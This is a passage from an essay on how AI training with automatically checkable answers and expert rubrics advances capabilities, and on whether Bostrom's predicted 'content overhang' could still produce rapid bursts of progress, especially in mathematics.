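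A problem can be hard even when a program can check its answer. GPT-6 Astra set the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved very few of the open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test. A program could check answers to both, but nobody knew an answer to the Erdős problems.

Developers are trying to extend this training by having experts list the requirements for a good answer, which a second model uses to score responses. This could work well for a tax return, where the requirements are mostly explicit. For a difficult piece of writing or a business decision, the list contains only what the expert thought to mention. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions may pass the tests although some are much better designed than others. Practice in one field may also not improve performance in another. The founder of a company that builds environments said that mathematics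 tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities.

### What became of Bostrom's content overhang

As the objector in the 2014 reading group expected, developers gave models public text while the models were still poor readers, and the models improved over many years rather than a few weeks. Bostrom had suggested that a machine might instead reach human level first and then improve very quickly by absorbing everything people had written.

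Another participant in *Superintelligence 6* defended Bostrom by arguing that the timing doesn't matter. A machine that reasoned as well as a person, with a computer's speed and memory, would surpass people as soon as it reached that level. This is a reasonable point about how capable such a machine would be, but making it means giving up the prediction of a sudden burst of learning afterwards. The argument also assumes that a machine reaches human level at a single moment. That moment is hard to identify, because current models know about far more subjects than any person and still fail at tasks that Bridgewater's staff find trivial.

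Some human knowledge is not yet available to AI systems. Most printed books have not been scanned, and companies and individuals hold enormous private records. A more intelligent model couldn't suddenly absorb these, because somebody first has to scan the books or agree to release the records. The same applies to skills that people have never recorded.

Bostrom's idea best fits text that models have already trained on but not fully learned from. They retain rare facts poorly and seldom connect two papers unless prompted. A more capable model could learn more from the same literature without anyone's permission or any new scanning. The enzyme search is a small example, and OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs may be a larger one, to the extent that those proofs combine published results.

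How fast this could raise a system's abilities depends on the field. In mathematics, a model can search for connections, have a program check the proofs and train on those that pass, so developers can use computing power to produce new training material. A shortage of text then adds little to recalcitrance, the term in Bostrom's equation for resistance to improvement. Rapid bursts of progress are plausible in mathematics, and the recent proofs may be the start of one, but progress in medicine would still have to wait for trials.
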